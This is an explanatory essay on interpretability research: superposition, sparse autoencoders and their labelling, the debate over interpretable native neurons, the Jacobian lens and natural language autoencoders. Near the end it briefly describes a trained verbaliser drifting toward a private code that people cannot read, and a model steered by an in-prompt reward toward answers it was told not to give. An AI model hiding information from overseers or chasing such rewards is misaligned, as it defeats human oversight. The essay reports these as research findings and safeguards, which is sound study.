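Bau and colleagues found that people could interpret most of the units in one layer of an image classifier. In other image models, some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things such as poetry and dice. Neurons in language models seemed much harder to interpret. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, but only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity.

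A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things, makes a poor variable. If a neuron responds to both poetry and dice, an experimenter can't tell from its value which one the input is about, and changing the value to affect how the model handles one may also affect how it handles the other.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, discussed an explanation called the superposition hypothesis. It says that a network can represent more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can hold three features with these codes:

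car = (1, 0), cat = (−0.5, 0.87), poem = (−0.5, −0.87).

The directions are 120 degrees apart. The next layer can detect a car by multiplying the activation by the car's code, number by number, and adding up the results. This gives 1 for a car and −0.5 for a cat or a poem, and a threshold at 0 removes the negative values. But the first neuron changes for all three features, so it has no single meaning.

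The scheme fails when features occur together. A car and a cat give (0.5, 0.87), so the reading for "car" is only 0.5. All three features together give (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time. That seems reasonable for text, since few sentences mention many topics. Real networks also have thousands of dimensions, with room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so their features can interfere much less than these three do.

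### A dictionary of directions

If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions. As Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write it, an activation x becomes a list of feature strengths f, and the strengths then give a reconstruction x̂:

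fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, wᵢ contains the weights that detect it, cᵢ sets the threshold for detecting it, and b is a constant vector. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of values in x. In the original version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Training also has to limit the lengths of the directions. Otherwise, shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

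The penalty is necessary because a dictionary this large can describe the same activation in many ways. In the two-neuron example, (−0.5, −0.87) is 1 × poem. It is also 2 × poem + 1 × car + 1 × cat, because the three directions add up to zero. The first description has a total strength of 1 and the second has 4, so the first gets a smaller penalty and training favors it.

The training objective rewards a dictionary for reconstructing activations accurately from a few entries. It doesn't include words or concepts, so it doesn't guarantee that people can name those entries. Sparsity is an assumption about the world, and the impossibility theorem for image factors showed that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

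The early results were encouraging. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to split some polysemantic neurons in an image classifier into simpler features and to find detectors for curves at angles that no known neuron covered. Grindrod's *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the history for language models. In 2023, Anthropic researchers published a dictionary of 4,096 features for a single-layer model. In 2024, they trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on a version of Claude. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at a high value, Claude's responses kept returning to the bridge and even identified Claude as the bridge.

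### How one feature got its label

Feature 3663 of the 2023 dictionary shows how a direction acquires a name. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large collection of text and record the feature's strength at every token.
2. Collect the passages where it is strongest. For feature 3663 these include "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared".
3. Show such passages to another language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common. Here the answer was words for physical actions and states that involve force or effort.
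4. Give this description to a third model, the judge, and ask it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages.
5. Score the description by comparing the predictions with the real strengths.

Grindrod read the passages that activated the feature most strongly and thought the label was slightly off, because the feature seems to respond to verbs that involve a part of the body. It was also active on "growing" in the fourth sentence of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator speaks of growing grim about the mouth. This involves a body part but no physical effort, so a judge using the automatic label would probably have missed it.

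The score in step 5 can hide much worse errors. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. In that case, if the feature is labeled only "Socrates", the judge correctly predicts no activity in the sample, and the score doesn't show that the label omits Los Angeles.

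### What the labels miss

A name should tell us both when a feature is active and what it changes, but even an accurate label of this kind predicts only the first. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied the second by calculating, from the weights alone, which output tokens each feature makes more likely. For example, one feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". They counted a feature's effect as meaningful if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if the effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

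On average, 24% of features passed in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 26% in the larger one. Liu and Deng then removed some of the features that passed while Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were running. In 88–100% of cases, depending on the layer, this changed the predicted token's score more than removing a comparable feature that had failed. However, the pass rates depend partly on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer for each criterion. A feature that fails may also have an effect that no list of words would reveal, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to.

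The features that matter most may have the worst labels. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the total strength on an average input, and in some they supplied over 30%. The features with the largest shares were harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicated one another. Averaging scores equally across all features hides this problem.

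A low score can result from a bad label or a bad feature, and the score alone doesn't show which. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps experts tell the difference. For each of 16,384 features, it shows explanations written by three language models and each explanation's scores on three measures. Some explanations miss a spelling pattern or topic shared by the texts the feature responds to, and a better prompt might fix those. But some features respond to texts with nothing in common, or split a concept with another feature at an arbitrary boundary, and a new label won't help with those.

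A feature can also have a good label without reflecting anything the network learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to emotion, because they had deliberately left out a statistical correction. A network with random weights can still respond differently to different words, so a dictionary may find nameable patterns in its activations. Researchers who want to attribute a feature to training should therefore compare it with what the same method finds in an untrained network.

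### Features that depend on the dictionary

A larger dictionary often changes the old features. If the features were a fixed stock of variables in the language model, it would only add new ones. A feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and calculus, which is harmless if the new boundaries make sense. Kim and colleagues describe worse cases, in which two features respond to different sets of mathematical terms and nobody can say what distinguishes the sets.

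Another problem is absorption, in which a feature seems to follow a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that a different feature covers. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "snake" as s + k, where s and k are perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "snake". A dictionary with separate entries for s and k needs a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. If it replaces k with the combined direction (s + k)/√2, it needs a strength of only 1.41 and reconstructs the activation just as well. But the feature for "starts with S" is now inactive on "snake", so switching it off to stop the model from using first letters would not change how the model represents that word.

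Leask and colleagues asked in 2025 whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They trained a second dictionary on the directions in a large one and found that many of the large dictionary's features were compounds of others. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Smaller dictionaries were incomplete, since they lacked information that larger ones contained.

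Dictionaries of the same size can also have largely different features and still reconstruct activations almost equally well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, pairing each feature with one in the reference. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched their counterparts after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. The reconstructions were almost as good as the reference's after 25 million.

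Ghosh and colleagues also review earlier work on this problem. One study found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features. Another found that features varying between runs add little to the reconstruction and lie in small sets of dimensions that recur across runs. Similarly, each run on the double pendulum found a different mixture of what seemed to be the same four quantities. The dimensions may be a property of the language model even when the individual features depend on the training run.

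The reconstruction also leaves out things that the language model uses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) gives a rough estimate that when a sparse autoencoder's output replaces the real activation at one layer, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers often described the same damage as a small rise in loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements take more computing power as the loss falls. The estimate applies to the autoencoders of 2024, and replacing activations at several layers at once could do more damage.

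Features can be useful without being complete or unique. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the ordinary activations did better than probes that used a few dictionary features, especially on kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison is fair for detecting a concept that somebody has already named and labelled, but it is weaker evidence about finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for, which a probe cannot do.

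### The case for native neurons

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence, that most neurons can be understood as they are, and that dictionaries were a detour.

The most famous polysemantic neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the best-known circuit, which seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, as superposition requires. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

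The last layer of InceptionV1 also had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Superposition also predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same neurons for unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and did not find this. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many types of car.

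This is strong evidence that the original disorder was not inevitable, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than the categories of an image collection. Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of one language model, Qwen3-32B. In current models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, so the audit counted the two sides, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. By contrast, when Anthropic rated neurons in its one-layer model for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

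Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because a tool that looked only at earlier text had missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Each explanation is convincing on its own, but an investigator who expects a neuron's inputs to be related can usually think of some relation. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on where one draws the line.

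In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published Goodfire's measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small perceptrons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways:

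- A judge with a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The experimenters switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity predicted from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair.
- The agents could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

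The first test is fairly easy to pass, because random text rarely touches on a neuron's topic. The second is much more informative, because it replaces the neuron with its description and checks whether the model still behaves correctly. Few labels of dictionary features have been tested this way. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is more modest than the essay's title suggests.

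Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Support from other groups therefore matters. An earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that tracing how a model computes an answer takes about as few neurons as dictionary features.

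*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), based on work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, suggests that neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts because earlier researchers labelled them by the texts that activate them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely in two seemingly unrelated texts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

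The John neuron is easy to name by its effect but hard to name by the inputs that activate it. An experimenter needs to know a neuron's effect to change what the model says, and its inputs to tell what the model has detected. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for both purposes. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adjusting neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

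### Replies to Goodfire

Critics have mostly questioned how far the measurements generalise. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the pruning test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed still rose, because larger models have many more neurons.

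| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Every neuron may still have a clear meaning, but these numbers show that an explanation in terms of clear neurons can be too long to read, at 286,000 neurons for each token. The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced suggest that far fewer neurons may be behind a particular answer. Bushnaq's point about loss also applies to the pruning test, because a 2.9% rise in loss may undo a good deal of training.

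The choice of model also matters. Goodfire's test left one expert in each layer untouched, the one that processes every token. If its neurons count as kept, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire's figure implies. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models. The router may explain part of this difference. If it sends an expert only tokens about law, a neuron in that expert can look very selective even if it would respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on the token. Cammarata says that ordinary and mixture-of-experts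 models gave similar results in the audits.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results cover. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. Descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is the generalisation test for variables applied to their names, and so far nobody has reported the results for such texts.

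The two sides may also each be partly right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the multilayer perceptrons, partly because the stream needs much more compression and partly because interference would add too much noise if features overlapped everywhere. This fits the earlier point that the axes of these neurons are special, while those of the stream are not.

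Even so, neurons can help to describe the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap explain that each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The perceptrons' contribution is therefore a weighted sum of directions, like a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, but it is exact, and its directions and weights come from the model itself. However, this sum leaves out what the attention heads add, and it may have many more active terms than the autoencoder's.

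### Whether a feature has a meaning of its own

In absorption, a feature for "starts with S" may be inactive on "snake" because another feature covers that word. Saying exactly what the first feature detects then requires knowing about the second. Grindrod discusses a related philosophical question about whether a word gets its meaning from its relations to many other words, as holism claims. Language models seem to suit holism, since the same words can be closest to "king" in two models that use entirely different axes. Sparse dictionaries suggest a rival view, that "king" may be a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader, each with its own meaning.

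One argument for the rival view is that an autoencoder rebuilds activations out of features, so the features must be parts of the activations. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and many different words could be rebuilt from a shared stock of them, but no strip would have a meaning. Fodor and McLaughlin made a similar complaint about the parts of a vector. The best answer to them came from edits that replaced one part and had the predicted effect. There is some evidence of this kind for dictionary features, such as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, but Grindrod notes that such experiments usually push a feature far beyond its normal range and often make the model produce nonsense.

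The features also don't look much like basic meanings. Four of them were noticeably active on "growing" in *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to first-person passages about time, and the last is feature 3663. The first alone supplies nearly all of the word's meaning. In a random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B, Grindrod found features for references to salt, air conditioning and video compression standards. A dictionary of 34 million features has far more entries than English has words, so its size doesn't force it to find a small set of meanings from which to build the rest.

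Fodor had raised a more general difficulty for such sets. If "red" consists of "coloured" and something else, the other part should be a possible meaning by itself. But anything specific enough to pick out red things already picks out coloured things, so "coloured" adds nothing. Giving the features strengths adds to the difficulty, because it is unclear what it would mean for a king to be half as royal. Grindrod concludes that the discovery of features does not refute holism about word meaning, provided that the features are countable.

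A feature's direction is definite enough for an intervention because it specifies exactly which vector to add or remove. The feature's name is less reliable, because adding an entry for "snake" to a sparse dictionary can switch off the entry for "starts with S", whereas a programmer can add a variable y to a program without changing when x is set. Native neurons avoid this particular problem because no researcher chooses how many there are. But in Cammarata's image networks, what one car neuron covers still depends on how many other car neurons the network has.

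## Reading a language model's state in words

Sparse dictionaries and lists of neurons start with unnamed units, which a person or another model has to label. Two 2026 Anthropic studies attach words to activations more directly. The Jacobian lens finds a direction for each token in a language model's vocabulary. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English, and a second network tests the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it.

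### A direction for every word

At its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. Researchers sometimes apply the same matrix to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. It works well near the end of the network, but earlier layers encode information differently, so the words it produces there often make no sense.

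Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this by measuring how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the final scores. Suppose the stream were a single number. Raising it by 0.01 might raise the score for "spider" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.02 in another, but lower it by 0.02 in a third. The rates of change, or derivatives, are then 3, 2 and −2, and their average is 1. In a real model the stream is a long list of numbers, so the derivatives form a table called a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over a thousand texts:

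J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(middle stream at position t), over all t′ ≥ t.

The word scores for an activation h are then

scores = W × norm(J × h),

where W is the model's own output matrix and norm is the rescaling that usually comes before it.

The average includes later positions, so the lens picks up words the model may produce later as well as the next word. Averaging over many texts also removes effects that occur in only one of them. The "spider" direction is therefore the one that generally makes the model more likely to produce "spider", either immediately or later in the text. Unlike the usual label for a dictionary feature, which comes from the texts that activate it, this label comes from the direction's effect on the output.

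As with a large sparse dictionary, many combinations of directions can add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues look for one that uses only a few directions, usually 25 at most, all with positive weights. They call the set of activations that such combinations can produce the J-space. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To replace one concept with another, they measure how much of each direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. If it contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap is

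new activation = activation − 4 × spider + 4 × ant,

which leaves 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else.

### Reporting, summoning and silent reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The method almost guarantees this result, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output.

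They also tested whether a model can bring a concept into the J-space on request. They told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the lens and then, at later layers, "seven". Without an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. Mentioning a concept could also activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so the fruit example is weak evidence of deliberate control. The arithmetic example is stronger evidence because the prompt did not contain the word "seven".

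The most important tests involve reasoning that the model doesn't write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal before recalling the number. "Spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee this result, because it only requires the "ant" direction to make the word "ant" more likely.

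On 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a random alternative from the same category produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same layers.

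Longer calculations showed a similar order. When Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens ranking in that order across the layers.

These swaps don't show whether other directions would work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variance in the naming task and about 10–15% in the two-step questions, but it produced most of the effect.

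| What they swapped | Naming an item (replacement in the top five) | Two-step questions (replacement's answer comes first) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens direction for the word | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space directions held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space at later layers. But the naming comparison favours the J-space part, because Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the swaps to the same size. The J-space part has 6–7% of the variance and only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling strengthens it nearly four times as much as the remainder.

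### One direction in many operations

A program can use the same variable in many operations. To see whether the model does this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the model's internal state as it processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the right answer for China each time. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number of successes to 101.

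Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. For small numbers, the model may calculate outside the J-space or use directions that differ from those of the number words. The swapped directions worked much less reliably than the role vector in Li and Webb's small networks, which worked for nearly every choice of tokens when the training data were diverse.

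The lens also has a binding problem, because its list of words does not record each word's role or how the words fit together. The layer and position at which a word appears supply some of this structure, as with 21 and 42. The basic lens shows only concepts that the vocabulary can express in a single token.

### Processing outside the J-space

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. It had meaningful content only in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, where about 25 directions were typically active at once. Many of these were related to a single idea. For example, after the model read only the word "shark", "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" also ranked high. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the J-space contained only about six of the words read so far at any moment, even counting every layer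 in this range.

To find out what depends on this small part, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on math word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

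Removing the directions also badly damaged translation and the answering of open trivia questions, which often require only one fact. This doesn't fully fit Anthropic's summary for general readers, which describes the result as a loss of higher-order cognitive functions, with fluent speech and the recall of simple facts left intact.

An experiment with a Spanish passage shows that the model can use the same information in two ways. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space, the model named the wrong language when asked. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

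When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping values in the forties for values in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke lines.

The model has a language variable and a line-length variable that an experimenter can name and set, but some of its computations use copies of the same information in unmapped places. The lens can identify only the copy in the J-space. Correcting that copy would change what the model reports about a text and how it reasons about it, but not its writing habits.

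### Words as a by-product of prediction

A sceptic can explain these word-linked directions as a by-product of training. A language model learns by predicting words, so much of what it computes must eventually affect word scores. The lens ranks the vocabulary for any activation, so it always produces a list of words, whether or not the model reasons with them. It also detects only words, so it cannot show that the model reasons in some other format.

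This objection weakens the reporting test and is a good reason not to treat every readable list as a thought, but it explains the results of the reasoning tests less well. If "spider" were only a word that the model had become slightly more likely to say, replacing it with "ant" should not make the model answer with the number of legs an ant has. A model that needs codes for words anyway may have learned to reuse them for calculation. The directions would then have started as a by-product, but they would still be variables if later computation used them.

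Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction that the sceptical account does not make. If the model reasons with things it might say, changing what it would say in a situation should change how it acts there. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, without training the ethical behaviour itself. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the new directions from the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

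The term "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space has some of the same functions. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, which is a separate question from whether the directions work as variables. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company invited outside experts to comment. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study was still changing while they discussed it with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

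The method also works on models other than Claude. Hugging Face's article reproduces a small example on an open model, and the website Neuronpedia hosts readouts for several others. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version, the J++ lens, and demonstrate it on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The original lens gives every position in the training texts equal weight, although some positions produce very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also calculates the derivatives differently and filters out spurious words afterwards. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it recovered intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the original. A word may therefore be missing from the original lens's readout because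 the lens is noisy, even if the model represents the variable.

### Describing an activation in English

A ranked list of tokens cannot express a thought such as "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a pair of networks to produce whole sentences instead (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Both start as copies of the model under study.

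The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where the code for a token would normally go, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description without seeing the original activation or text, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Training minimises the average of

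‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the estimate. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation).

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the two networks reduce it to 0.15, they explain 0.7 of the variance.

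The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, because each description comes with a correct activation. The verbaliser can't, because it samples its words one at a time and the error doesn't vary smoothly with the choice of word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning instead, so that a description became more likely if the reconstructor could rebuild the activation well from it.

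This objective doesn't require readable English. The two networks, both copies of a large model, could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the verbaliser began to write garbled text while its score rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both networks a warm start before the main training, using Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of many texts. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. During the main training, they added a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's word choices diverge from those it would have made after the warm start.

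The warm start alone explained about 0.3–0.4 of the variance, and full training raised this to 0.6–0.8. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The writing did get worse during training.

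### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

One experiment asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its usual ending was "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's description already mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested this in five steps:

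1. Take the description of the activation at the line break.
2. Change "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout.
3. Have the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited description into activations.
4. Subtract the first from the second to get a direction Δ.
5. Add this direction to the model's real activation at the line break, and let the model finish the couplet.

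The last step is

h ← h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change relative to the length of h. Using the difference means that any errors common to both reconstructions cancel out.

When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But the edit worked only about half the time, and it sometimes produced odd lines, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because the plan matters more at another layer, several tokens share the plan, or the reconstruction is too imprecise.

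A simpler explanation is that the direction makes the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The descriptions mentioned the reward, although the model never did. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting direction at one token of the instructions, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random direction had less effect. The edit didn't specify a number, so it must have affected something the model uses to choose one.

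### Unexpected replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts entirely in English. In one case, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations that each ended in a different language. In every conversation, the descriptions mentioned the final language long before the model used it, and almost never mentioned another foreign language. The model seemed to have inferred that the user was really a speaker of that language.

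This suggested that somebody had translated a set of training prompts into English but left the answers in the original languages, which would have taught the model to look for small signs of a user's native language and reply in it. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this kind.

The descriptions did not prove the explanation, but they were useful because a researcher who had seen only the Russian replies could have suspected many other causes. The training pairs are much stronger evidence because they exist independently of the verbaliser. Retraining the model without them would directly test whether they caused the replies. If the diagnosis is right, the problem can be repaired by correcting the data rather than searching for weights to edit.

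### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. In the rabbit example, the descriptions quoted lines that were not in the prompt. These errors are easy to catch by comparing the description with the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect.

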